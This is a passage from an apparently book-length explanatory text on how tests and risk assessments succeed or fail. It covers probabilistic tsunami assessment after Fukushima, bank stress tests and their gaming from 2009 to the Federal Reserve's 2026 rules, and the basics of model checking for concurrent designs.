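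The JNES engineers were judging their own work after the event, and their list omitted the loss of power connections between neighbouring reactors, which also happened. Still, they deserve credit for publishing the main sequence in 2008, before it happened. But TEPCO could not tell from a list of scenarios whether to expect such an accident once in a thousand years or once in a million.

Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017), in *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, later calculated what tsunami frequencies an analyst might have obtained the day before the disaster. They compared two models at a point off the Fukushima coast where the sea is 150 metres deep. The older model followed official forecasts from before 2011, which divided the sea floor into regions and assumed earthquakes no larger than those already known. The newer model allowed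 22 segments of the plate boundary to rupture in various combinations, producing earthquakes of up to magnitude 9.6.

| Average frequency | Tsunami height, older model | Tsunami height, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 2 m | 4 m |
| Once in 10,000 years | 3 m | 16 m |
| Once in 100,000 years | 5 m | 25 m |

The 2011 tsunami was about 6.9 metres high at that point. According to the older model, a wave of that height would occur less than once in a million years. The newer model put it at roughly once in a thousand. (The heights in the table suggest that it would be somewhat rarer than that.)

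Nobody had made either calculation before the disaster, and Sugino and colleagues built the newer model partly from measurements of the 2011 tsunami, so it was almost certain to account for that tsunami. However, one of their checks used only earlier data. Earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases, in a fairly regular pattern. The researchers estimated that pattern from earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7 recorded between 1980 and February 2011, then extended it to magnitude 9. The result nearly matched the official estimate of how often earthquakes like the 2011 one occur. The records from before the disaster therefore gave no reason to rule out such an earthquake, as the older model had done by limiting magnitudes to those already known.

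This matters because leaving a hazard out of the worked example's table is a different mistake from listing it with too low a frequency. An analyst can test how much an underestimate would change the total by multiplying each frequency by ten, but that test cannot reveal a missing hazard.

TEPCO and JNES had both considered tsunamis, but the older forecasts left out an earthquake that ruptured several regions at once. This omission led to the very low estimated frequency of a 6.9-metre wave. An analyst who looked only at the final hazard curve would have seen the low frequency but no sign that the main cause of such a wave was missing. Analysts had also left out the combination of earthquake and tsunami. Ebisawa and colleagues acknowledge that they and others had developed assessments of the two hazards separately. At Fukushima, damage from the earthquake contributed to the loss of grid power,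 and the tsunami then disabled the generators that should have replaced it.

To find omitted hazards, analysts need to search more widely, for example by examining geological evidence of ancient tsunamis and records of similar faults elsewhere. When analysts may have underestimated a hazard, engineers can instead add protection that works even if the estimate is wrong. JSCE drew both lessons from Fukushima, finding that the plant was designed for too low a tsunami and was poorly prepared for a higher one.

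Two other plants hit by the same tsunami show why the details of that protection matter. Before building the Onagawa plant, its operator consulted local residents about past tsunamis and chose ground 14.8 metres high. The ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake but still stood above the 13-metre tsunami. But seawater rose through an opening for a tide gauge and ran along a trench into a basement, where it submerged a cooling pump and left one reactor with only one of its three emergency generators working. At Tokai Daini, workers had built a higher wall around the seawater pumps but had not finished sealing the holes through it. Water came in, and one of three emergency generators stopped. Inspectors looking for ways water could enter could have noticed the openings at either plant without a hazard curve.

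### Tsunami assessment since 2011

The Atomic Energy Society of Japan published the country's first standard for probabilistic tsunami assessment in December 2011, nine months after the Fukushima disaster. TEPCO has since applied the method to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its plant on the Sea of Japan coast. *Tsunami PRA and Its Protective Measures at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant* (Souma, Imai and colleagues, 2026) gives results for Unit 7. Using a model from 2013, the company estimated that tsunamis would cause core damage 210 times per million years without the new defences, and 0.1 times with seawalls, watertight doors and extra emergency equipment. A more detailed model from 2024 traced how water would run across the site and included leaks where pipes and cables pass through walls. Floodwater entered the buildings at lower tsunami heights and in a different order in this model,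 and the estimate with the defences in place rose to 0.23 times per million years.

These are the operator's own figures, and they depend on how often very high tsunamis occur. Tsunamis above about 17 metres are more likely to flood the reactor building, and if it floods, staff have no effective way to prevent core damage. TEPCO incorporated lessons from Fukushima into its hazard curve, and the faults in the Sea of Japan are different, so there is no particular reason to expect another thousandfold error. But an error of that size in the frequency of the highest waves could raise the estimate to around 200 per million years, about what it was without the defences.

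The ranking of causes is more useful for deciding what to fix. Watertight doors left open rank behind only damage to the seawall and to certain transformers. TEPCO is considering buzzers, sensors and more staff training. But it has kept the size of each cause's contribution confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the doors matter.

Souma and colleagues also describe how TEPCO uses the method to limit risky maintenance. One job requires workers to remove a device that stops water from flowing back through a drain. While it is missing, a tsunami more than 3.5 metres above sea level could disable all three sets of cooling pumps. If that happened, the modelled chance of core damage would be 23%. TEPCO calculates how long the work can last before it adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage. The limit would be about 16 days if such a tsunami came once in 1,000 years,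 and less than two days if it came once in 100 years.

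## What bank stress tests have revealed and missed

In a stress test, bank supervisors calculate whether each large bank has enough capital to survive an imagined recession. Capital is the recorded value of what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it is how much the bank can lose before it becomes insolvent. A bank with too little capital can look healthy for years, because few borrowers default in good times.

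### From a scenario to a capital ratio

In its annual test, the Federal Reserve (2026) uses models and data reported by banks to estimate how each bank would fare in a given scenario. The scenario specifies paths for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. One model might estimate how many mortgage borrowers would default if unemployment reached 10% and house prices fell 30%. Another might estimate how much the bank would still earn from interest and fees. Supervisors subtract the losses from the bank's capital, add the income and divide the result by risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe bonds.

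Suppose a bank has capital of 120 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario it loses 60 and earns 25. Ignoring tax, dividends and any change in its assets, its ratio becomes:

(120 − 60 + 25) / 1,000 = 8.5%

The minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes. It would fall to the minimum only if its losses reached 100, two-thirds more than the model's estimate.

The scenario is the trigger and the calculated ratio is the oracle. The recession is hypothetical, so any error in the inputs carries through to the result. If the bank has already lost 20 on loans it still records at full value, it really starts with 100 and ends at 6.5%, with half the margin it appeared to have. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that depositors all ask for their money at once.

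### The American test of 2009

The US government ran its first stress test of the large banks in early 2009, when investors had lost confidence in them and could not tell how much each would lose on mortgages. In *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that more than 150 specialists had examined the 19 largest bank holding companies, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

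*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) reports that the 19 banks tested would lose about $600 billion over two years in the harsher of two scenarios. Their loan losses would reach 9.1% of the value of their loans, a higher two-year rate than American banks had suffered even in the 1930s. All 19 had met the legal minimum capital ratios at the end of 2008, but 10 would have needed another $185 billion to stay above the test's thresholds.

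Nearly all of these 10 had enough capital by a broad definition but too little common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. By the time the Federal Reserve published the results in May, asset sales, changes to existing securities and higher earnings than the scenario assumed had reduced the shortfall to $75 billion.

The banks had until November to raise the money. Any that could not find private investors could apply to the Treasury, through the same programme under which, according to Congress's auditors at the GAO, regulators had set up the test. The option of Treasury money made it safer to publish large shortfalls. Supervisors who announce a large shortfall that nobody can fill may start a run on the bank, and investors know that this gives supervisors a motive to report only small ones.

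Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009, said in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the government backstop had played a big role in the 2009 stress test's success. Nine of the 10 banks that needed more capital raised it privately by the deadline. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, took public money. Bank shares recovered after the results, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default fell back to where it was before the worst of the crisis.

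### Discovery or reassurance

The test may have worked because it revealed weaknesses that investors didn't know about. Or investors may have feared the worst about every bank until the test, backed by Treasury money, convinced them that none of the 19 would be allowed to collapse. Economists have tried to separate these explanations with event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the wider market's movement.

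*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that before the results appeared, investors had largely worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Among banks that investors expected to be equally weak, those with larger announced shortfalls had worse returns.

To measure what investors expected, the economists used share prices from an earlier date, when the government set out the terms of its support and announced that the test would not lead it to nationalise banks. They reasoned that this announcement would matter only for banks that investors expected to fall short. In Liberty Street Economics (2011), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they concluded that both the announcement and the test results had informed investors. They also argued that if the panic was mainly about a lack of information, the test had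 ended it by supplying vital information.

Other economists found no effect on share prices when the results came out. This is weaker evidence that the tests revealed nothing new than it seems, because good news about one bank and bad news about another can cancel out in an average. A test that reveals something should affect different banks' share prices differently, as Morgan and colleagues found. This also happened after a European test in 2014, when the weaker banks' shares did significantly worse than the stronger banks'.

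*How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* compared tests from 2009 to 2013 and found that markets reacted very positively to the first American test and less to later ones. Both explanations could account for this, since later tests had less panic to calm and probably less to reveal. Later results also affected how much banks could pay their shareholders, which could move share prices by itself. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021), two Federal Reserve economists, compared how different asset prices reacted and found that investors also valued the results as signals of resilience.

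The evidence suggests that the 2009 stress test revealed some new information, though less than its reputation implies, and that public money made it safe to disclose. It is impossible to say how much the results would have achieved without that support, because investors already knew about it when they saw the results.

### European banks that passed and then failed

European supervisors tested 91 banks in 2010 and 90 in 2011. They too published results for each bank, but no common European fund could put capital directly into a bank that failed the test. A government that admitted its banks had a large shortfall might have had to fill it alone, and some governments were struggling to borrow.

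| Test | Banks tested | Banks short of capital | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion |
| Europe, 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| Europe, 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion |
| Euro area, 2014 | 130 | 25 | €25 billion |

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the EU-wide stress test in July 2010. In November, Ireland accepted an €85 billion rescue package, with up to €35 billion set aside for its banks, and in December the state took control of Allied Irish. In March 2011, Ireland's central bank published the results of its own test, for which outside specialists had examined the banks' loans and projected much heavier losses. The central bank ordered four banks, including those two, to raise €24 billion.

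The 2010 scenario also applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading. It assumed no such losses on the rest, which made up most of their government bonds, even though investors were worried that Greece would default.

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European stress test in July 2011 with a capital ratio of about 10% after the simulated recession, twice the 5% threshold. By October it needed a rescue, and the Belgian government bought its Belgian business. Dexia had financed long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and lenders stopped renewing the loans. The test had included higher borrowing costs, but not lenders refusing to lend at any price. The 2011 test was the only European exercise in the 2009–2013 comparison to produce a significant negative market reaction.

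The 2011 test itself helped keep the shortfall small. Banks knew it was coming and raised about €50 billion in the first four months of the year. Without that money, 20 banks would have fallen short by a combined €27 billion or so.

Before the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, it ran a stress scenario and also checked the banks' data. In its asset quality review, inspectors examined the loan files of about 119,000 borrowers to check whether each was likely to repay and whether the collateral was worth what the bank claimed. The ECB concluded that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion. It also raised the total of loans classed as non-performing by €136 billion, or about 18%, partly by applying a common definition.

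The file review identified loans that were already bad, so its findings, like those of the walkdowns at nuclear plants, did not depend on a scenario such as a recession. Of the 25 banks found short of capital after the review and the stress test, 12 had already raised enough that year to cover the shortfall.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank that served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. When it sold bonds at a loss and tried to raise capital, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day.

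Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had never undergone a supervisory stress test. CU Times (2023) reported that the bank's executives had successfully lobbied for a 2018 law that raised the size at which annual testing began. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that SVB would have faced its first test in 2024. Under the older rules, it would have faced annual tests from 2020.

But the tests of those years would probably not have exposed SVB's problem. Only the 2013 and 2015 scenarios included sharply rising rates, and all 31 banks passed in 2015. The other scenarios usually combined a recession with falling rates, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The American Bankers Association (2022) noted that by mid-2022, actual interest rates had far exceeded those in that year's scenario, while unemployment was less than half the assumed level.

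A scenario with rising rates might not have exposed SVB's weakness either, because the rules let SVB ignore most of the fall in its bonds' value when it calculated its capital. Its capital ratio at the end of 2022 was 12.1%. According to the Federal Reserve's review, counting losses on the bonds classed as available for sale would have reduced this to 10.4%, still more than twice the minimum. SVB had about $15 billion of further losses, more than its $13.7 billion of capital, on bonds it said it would hold until they matured. Neither ratio included those losses.

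Paul Kupiec, an economist who testified to the Senate about SVB's failure, argued that anyone could have seen from the bank's ordinary regulatory filings, without a stress test, that it was probably insolvent. He also denied that the 2018 law had anything to do with the failure (Kupiec, 2023). The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that examiners should have looked closely at the risk from rising interest rates (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). The Federal Reserve's review put more weight on the 2018 law. Among other things, the older rules would have required SVB to run its own tests with scenarios suited to its business, which might have helped it notice the danger.

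A separate liquidity rule requires some banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals. CU Times cited an industry group's finding that SVB would have passed such a test easily. According to the Federal Reserve's figures, SVB would have met a reduced version of the rule but would have been about $14 billion short of the full version in February 2023. An extra $14 billion would have covered only a third of one day's withdrawals.

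Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* (2023) criticized the main 2023 scenario for assuming falling rates again. In 2024 the Federal Reserve ran a separate exercise with rising rates, described in its *Purpose of an Exploratory Analysis* (2024). Banks had to assume that customers would move a fifth of their non-interest-bearing deposits into accounts that paid interest. In a simulated severe recession, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 2.7 percentage points to 10.0%. This exercise was closer to SVB's situation, but it assumed that customers would move their money within the bank instead of withdrawing it. The Federal Reserve also published only combined results, which could easily hide one very weak bank.

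### What it means when every bank passes

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that all 32 banks in its June 2026 test stayed above the minimum capital ratio. Together they would lose $708 billion in the hypothetical recession, about $625 billion of it on loans, and their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%. The results changed no bank's capital requirement because the Federal Reserve had frozen the requirements until 2027 while it revised its models.

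The ratio fell so little because the models projected a lot of income. In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), the banks earn $719 billion after expenses over nine quarters, enough to cover all their losses and leave a pre-tax profit of about $1 billion. When banks have recently earned more, the models project more interest income in a recession (Federal Reserve, 2026). If a real recession reduced that income sharply, the ratio would fall further.

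With risk-weighted assets of about $12.6 trillion, the banks would still have to lose roughly another $840 billion before their combined ratio reached 4.5%, which would make their total losses more than twice as large as projected. Some banks have a smaller margin. First Citizens, which bought much of SVB after it failed, falls from 11.2% to 6.7%. The result is good evidence that these banks could survive a deep recession roughly like the one described, if their records are accurate.

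The 32 passes are much weaker evidence about other dangers. The scenario again had interest rates falling, with the three-month rate dropping to 0.1%, and it did not include a run by depositors. The passes are also not 32 independent trials, because every bank faced the same recession and was assessed with the same models. If the models underestimate credit-card losses, they may do so for every bank that issues cards.

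The pass rate is also weak evidence of the test's sensitivity. Supervisors could estimate sensitivity by running the models on failed banks' records from a year or two before each failure and counting how many of those banks the models would have flagged. SVB would be a useful case, run once with the falling interest rates that stress scenarios usually assume and once with the rates that actually followed.

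## When a recurring test becomes predictable: the evidence from bank supervision

Supervisors repeat their stress tests, so banks have time to learn how to get a good result. Critics who complain that the tests become predictable conflate three things: results that anyone could forecast, honest preparation, and gaming.

### Forecasting, preparation and gaming

A bank may be able to forecast its result simply because neither its loans nor the test has changed much, which is not suspicious. A bank may also prepare honestly. European banks raised about €50 billion before the 2011 test, which allowed them to absorb larger losses, so the test had made them safer before it began. Gaming, by contrast, lowers a bank's projected losses without changing its real ones.

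Suppose a bank can hold two kinds of loan, A and B, and both would lose 10% of their value in a recession. The supervisors' model predicts 10% for A but only 4% for B.

| Holdings | Projected loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 7% | 10% |
| All B | 4% | 10% |

Selling its A loans and buying B loans cuts the bank's projected loss from 7% to 4% but doesn't change its true loss. If it has €100 billion of loans and the better result allows it to pay another €3 billion to shareholders, it ends up less safe than before.

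This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. B loans require less capital, so they look more profitable, and managers who only wanted the best return would buy them. Supervisors can't detect the problem by rerunning the same model, because the projected loss would also fall if the bank had moved into safer loans. They need a separate estimate of the losses, such as one from a second model that the banks have not seen.

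### How predictable the American results became

*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared the results of 18 banks from year to year. Between 2013 and 2014, the correlation between projected losses, by bank and type of loan, was 0.99. Much of this reflects size, since a bank with ten times the loans tends to have about ten times the losses every year. Loss rates (losses divided by loans) were less predictable, with a correlation of 0.58 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.74 between 2013 and 2014. Without one extreme figure for Goldman Sachs, these correlations were 0.84 and 0.90. The correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.98 for credit cards and from 0.10 to 0.41 for second mortgages.

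More surprisingly, different scenarios produced nearly the same pattern of losses. In 2014 the Federal Reserve published results for two imagined recessions, each defined by 252 numbers (28 economic variables over nine quarters), so the two could have hurt different banks and different types of loan. Yet when Glasserman and Tangirala plotted each bank's loss rates in one scenario against those in the other, the points fell almost on a straight line, which explained 96% of the variation on average. Bank of America's losses, for example, were a little over 25% higher in the harsher scenario across all seven types of loan. The second scenario therefore added little information. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended using more scenarios and making them differ in kind as well as severity.

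They also checked whether the 2014 results moved share prices. Among the 17 banks with traded shares, the correlation between projected loss rates and the next day's unexpected returns was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. With so few banks, a correlation had to be about 0.48 or more to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The Federal Reserve also announced at the same time that Citigroup had failed a related review because of weak internal processes.

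This evidence does not show that banks gamed the test, since slow-changing loans and a stable model would produce the same correlations. Glasserman and Tangirala worried that banks would tailor their choices to a familiar test and create risks that were harder to detect, but they did not measure whether any bank had done so.

### European banks' changing models

In the EU-wide tests, banks project their own losses with their own models, and supervisors review the results. A bank can therefore improve its result by changing its model. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for this in the 2014 and 2016 tests. They had no access to the models, so they estimated how each bank's published loss rates varied with growth, unemployment and inflation in different countries. They then ran the estimated 2014 models on the 2016 test, and the other way round. For 50 banks,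 the total losses in the harsher scenario were:

| Scenario and loans | With 2014 models | With 2016 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €254 billion | €387 billion |
| 2016 | €237 billion | €179 billion |

The banks' 2014 models gave lower losses on the 2014 test than their 2016 models did, and the 2016 models gave lower losses on the 2016 test. In 2016 the new models reduced total losses by about a quarter. If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses would have been higher by an average of 1.7% of their core capital, and by 15% for the ten banks that benefited most. For the bank in the earlier example, with capital of 120 and risk-weighted assets of 1,000, 15% would be another 18 in losses, or 1.8 percentage points of its capital ratio.

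The banks that the new scenario would have hurt most under their old models also tended to gain the most from changing those models. This remained true after Niepmann and Stebunovs controlled for measured changes in loan risk. In a later article, *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, they wrote that some banks had manipulated the results.

The evidence that banks changed their models to make themselves look better is limited. When the economists fed in the growth and unemployment that actually occurred, the 2016 models explained 50% of the variation in banks' real loan losses and the 2014 models 48%. If banks had changed their models only to look better, we might expect the new ones to predict worse. The main comparison is also statistically weak because both the harm from the new scenario and the benefit of the new model depend on an estimate of what the old model would have predicted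 in 2016. If that estimate is too high for some bank, both the harm and the benefit will seem larger than they were. Estimation error alone could therefore produce part of the pattern.

Investors' reactions are harder to explain away. After the 2016 results, banks whose model changes had reduced losses most saw larger rises in their share prices, and also in the cost of insuring their debt against default. If their loans had really become safer, that insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements, which would leave more money for shareholders and less protection for lenders. (These figures come from the 2018 draft of a paper published as *Modeling your stress away* (2024).)

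There is less evidence that banks rearranged their loans, as in the A and B example. Banks whose portfolios had become riskier by the end of 2015 tended to face a milder scenario in 2016, which could mean that they had predicted the scenario and taken more risk. But the relationship was significant in only one of two versions of the calculation, and Niepmann and Stebunovs prefer the explanation that an improving economy both makes a country's scenario milder and encourages its banks to take risks. A direct check would compare a bank's holdings on the test date with those a few weeks before and after.

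### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Before the 2008 crisis, the United States had published one stress test in full, and it applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies, founded by the government, buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. A 1992 law required their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to use a stress test to set a capital requirement, and to describe the test precisely enough for anyone with the data to run it. OFHEO published every equation and parameter.

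The test took effect in 2002. In a paper written for Fannie Mae that year, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion of public money.

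Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. For 2008, the model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years, but about 2.5% did. The economists ran the model with actual house prices and interest rates, so a mild scenario cannot explain the error.

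Re-estimating the model every quarter, using only the data available at the time, would have roughly halved the errors after 2006. In the older data, borrowers with a deposit below 10% were about four times as likely to default as those with a deposit of 40% or more. By the end of 2008, the updated estimate was that they were sixteen times as likely.

With the original model, the test didn't require more than the legal minimum of capital against these mortgages until the quarter in which the government took over. An updated model with extra variables, such as local unemployment, would have required more in the second quarter of 2007. If OFHEO had also used the fall in house prices that was about to happen, the warning would have come by the third quarter of 2006, two years before the rescue. In OFHEO's scenario, prices rose for two and a half years and then fell 11% from their peak, whereas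 the actual fall was 18%.

Even the improved test had a large gap, because it covered only loans the companies already held. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. If the test had been run in 2004 with the real crash as its scenario, it would have shown that the companies needed no capital to survive, a result Frame and colleagues consider implausible.

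The economists partly blame publication of the model for OFHEO's failure to update it. Any change required a formal proposal, public comment and republication, and might offend Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two powerful companies that spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. This explanation is plausible, but the economists had no similar agency with a secret model for comparison. A better-protected supervisor might have updated a published model, and a secret model can also become outdated.

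The case is weaker evidence of gaming. Frame and colleagues argue that publishing the model would have let the companies take risks that it captured badly. OFHEO's model ignored credit scores and missing proof of income, two obvious places to look for such risks, but adding them barely improved the forecasts. Local house prices and unemployment helped much more, and the companies didn't control those.

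### The case for secrecy and the case against

Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued in 2016 that fully disclosing the Fed's stress-test model would let banks design their portfolios around it and take risks where it was weak. Banks reply that they may prepare carefully and still fail unexpectedly, at great expense. Leitner and Williams built a mathematical model in which both complaints are correct (*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, 2020; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2023).

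In the model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset because it doesn't bear the full social cost of a failure, but society benefits from the risky asset only if it would keep enough of its value in a crisis. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test, while one with the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a threshold. If the bank fails, it must sell the asset and pay a penalty.

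If the regulator reveals the estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever it will pass, even if it knows that the estimate is too high. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to guess. Let *p* be its chance of passing, *G* its gain if it passes and *c* its cost if it fails. It buys only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Suppose a bank loses three times as much by failing as it gains by passing. It then buys an asset only if it estimates the chance of passing at above 75%. A bad asset is less likely than a good one to receive such a high estimate, so the bank has a reason to act on what it knows. But it will also reject a good asset with a 70% chance of passing, which is the lost investment that banks complain about.

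The regulator can correct this by making the test easier. If a lower threshold raises the good asset's chance of passing to 80% and leaves the bad asset's chance below 75%, the bank will buy only the good one. Leitner and Williams prove that when the regulator can set the threshold freely, secrecy is always better than full disclosure.

Partial disclosure can work even better when the bank is very keen to buy the risky asset. If the bank would lose only half as much by failing as it would gain by passing, it will buy at any chance of passing above one in three. A threshold high enough to deter it from buying bad assets would fail many good ones. Instead, the regulator can announce only whether its estimate is above or below some cutoff. If the bank hears "below", it expects to fail and doesn't buy. If it hears "above", it will take some excessive risks, but the regulator no longer needs to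 fail so many good assets to keep it cautious.

Whether secrecy or disclosure is better depends on the theory's assumptions. If banks differ enough but must all face the same threshold, no threshold suits them all, and full disclosure is better than secrecy. The theory also treats the accuracy of the regulator's estimate as fixed, so outsiders cannot improve it by finding mistakes. That leaves out one of the main arguments for openness, although publishing OFHEO's model did not get it corrected. The theory also gives no estimate of how much secrecy reduces lending. Leitner and Williams cite evidence that banks made fewer mortgages when they were unsure about a coming regulation, but that evidence concerns a different rule.

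Banks make a separate argument about due process. The American test determines how much capital each bank must hold, so banks say they should be able to examine and challenge the models, as they could with other binding rules. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, adds that the results are inherently volatile and that different modelling assumptions could change them significantly. A bank will find it hard to plan its lending and dividends if its requirement may jump for such reasons.

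### The rules of September 2026

In December 2024, banking groups sued the Federal Reserve, seeking more openness about its stress test and a say in it. On 30 September 2026, the Fed adopted two final rules that gave them much of what they wanted. The board voted 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

Under one rule, the Federal Reserve will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. The rule also sets the models for the 2027 test and changes the test's calendar. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one that causes a bank the larger loss will count. A bank that arranges its trades to withstand one shock may still lose heavily under the other. Banks will be better able to adjust to the scenarios if they see them before the date on which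 the Federal Reserve measures their holdings.

The other rule bases each bank's requirement on the average of its last two results. It takes effect in 2028 so that the average includes only results from models on which the public has commented. The Federal Reserve expects the changes together to reduce year-to-year swings in the requirements by about 50% without materially changing the total. Averaging alone would halve the swings if each year's result were independent of the last. But averaging also delays the response to real changes in risk. If a bank's projected fall in its capital ratio grows from 3 to 5 percentage points because its loans have become riskier, its requirement will reflect a fall of only 4 points in the first year. Averaging doesn't remove the reward for gaming the test, because a flattering result counts half as much but for two years instead of one.

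Michael Barr cast the dissenting vote on the changes. He warned that they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*, a Brazilian news report. He feared that supervisors would rely on a test that lacked credibility and could no longer show whether the largest banks had enough capital.

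The OFHEO case gives some support to that fear, because the Federal Reserve has now accepted a similar duty to consult before making material changes to a model. But the Fed will consult every year, whereas OFHEO never changed its default model while the test was in use. The Fed has already opened a 60-day consultation on how it projects fees and other non-interest income, which can offset much of a bank's losses in the test. If it keeps making such revisions even when they raise banks' requirements, it will have avoided OFHEO's main mistake.

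The banks' trade groups welcomed the rules, saying that public participation would make the test more accurate. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a different view from Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets. He argued that the Federal Reserve should stop using an increasingly hollow exercise to set capital requirements and instead use stress tests flexibly, to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. If the test did not set their requirements, banks would have less reason to game it, but also less reason to raise capital before it.

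## Model checking: searching every state of a design

Engineers who design computer systems can sometimes have a program try every scenario that a design allows, whereas bank supervisors test one or two at a time and banks can learn which to expect. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently developed this technique, called model checking, in 1981. *Turing Lecture* explains that the engineer supplies an abstract model of the design and a precise statement of how it must behave. A program called a model checker then determines whether the statement is true of the model and, if not, produces an example of the model breaking it.

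### Two processes and one counter

Suppose two processes, A and B, must each add 1 to a counter that starts at 0. Each reads the counter, then writes back the value it read plus 1. The counter should end at 2.

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment. In this example, it consists of the counter's value, how far each process has got and what each has read. A transition is a single step from one state to another, such as A reading the counter. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. Here, the invariant is that the counter must be 2 whenever both processes have finished. A counterexample is a sequence of transitions from the starting state to one where the invariant is false.

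Each process must read before it writes, which leaves six possible orderings:

| Order of steps | Final count |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

In the last four orderings, both processes read 0 and write 1, so one update is lost. A model checker would report one of these orderings as a counterexample, which the engineer could follow step by step to see what went wrong. One repair is to combine each process's read and write into an indivisible step.

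Ordinary testing can easily miss this bug, even though four of the six orderings trigger it. If each process finishes in a millionth of a second, they may rarely overlap until the system is busy. Longer processes are harder to test because their steps can be ordered in more ways. Two ten-step processes have 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 possible orderings. If only one caused a failure and all were equally likely, testers would need about 550,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A third ten-step process would raise the number of orderings to about 5.6 trillion.

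### Coping with too many states

A model checker needs to explore what can follow from each state only once, so it can skip a state it has already explored. It therefore doesn't have to follow every ordering separately. All four bad orderings above, for example, end in the same state. But the number of states also grows quickly. Ten components that can each be in ten conditions have up to 10 billion combinations, and an eleventh multiplies that by ten. Engineers therefore leave out detail and model perhaps three machines instead of 300.

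Symbolic methods extend the search by using one formula to represent many states. For example, "the counter is below 1,000" covers a thousand values without listing them. *Temporal Logic Model Checking* describes how binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store such formulas, let researchers check systems many orders of magnitude larger than before. Bounded methods search only for failures that occur within a chosen number of steps. They can find bugs in systems too large to search completely, but a clean result with a bound of 30 steps is no evidence against a failure that takes 35.

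Shrinking the system can also hide errors. Engineers checking the design of a Sun multiprocessor found an error that they thought intensive simulation was very unlikely to detect. It appeared only in models with more than three processing nodes, so a two-node model would have missed it.

### Finds in hardware, security and drivers

Hardware designers were early users of model checking. In a computer with several processors, each keeps copies of data in its own fast memory, or cache, and a cache protocol is meant to stop them from using outdated copies. In the early 1990s, Clarke's group found errors in the cache protocol of Futurebus+, an industry standard that engineers had checked only by informal methods.

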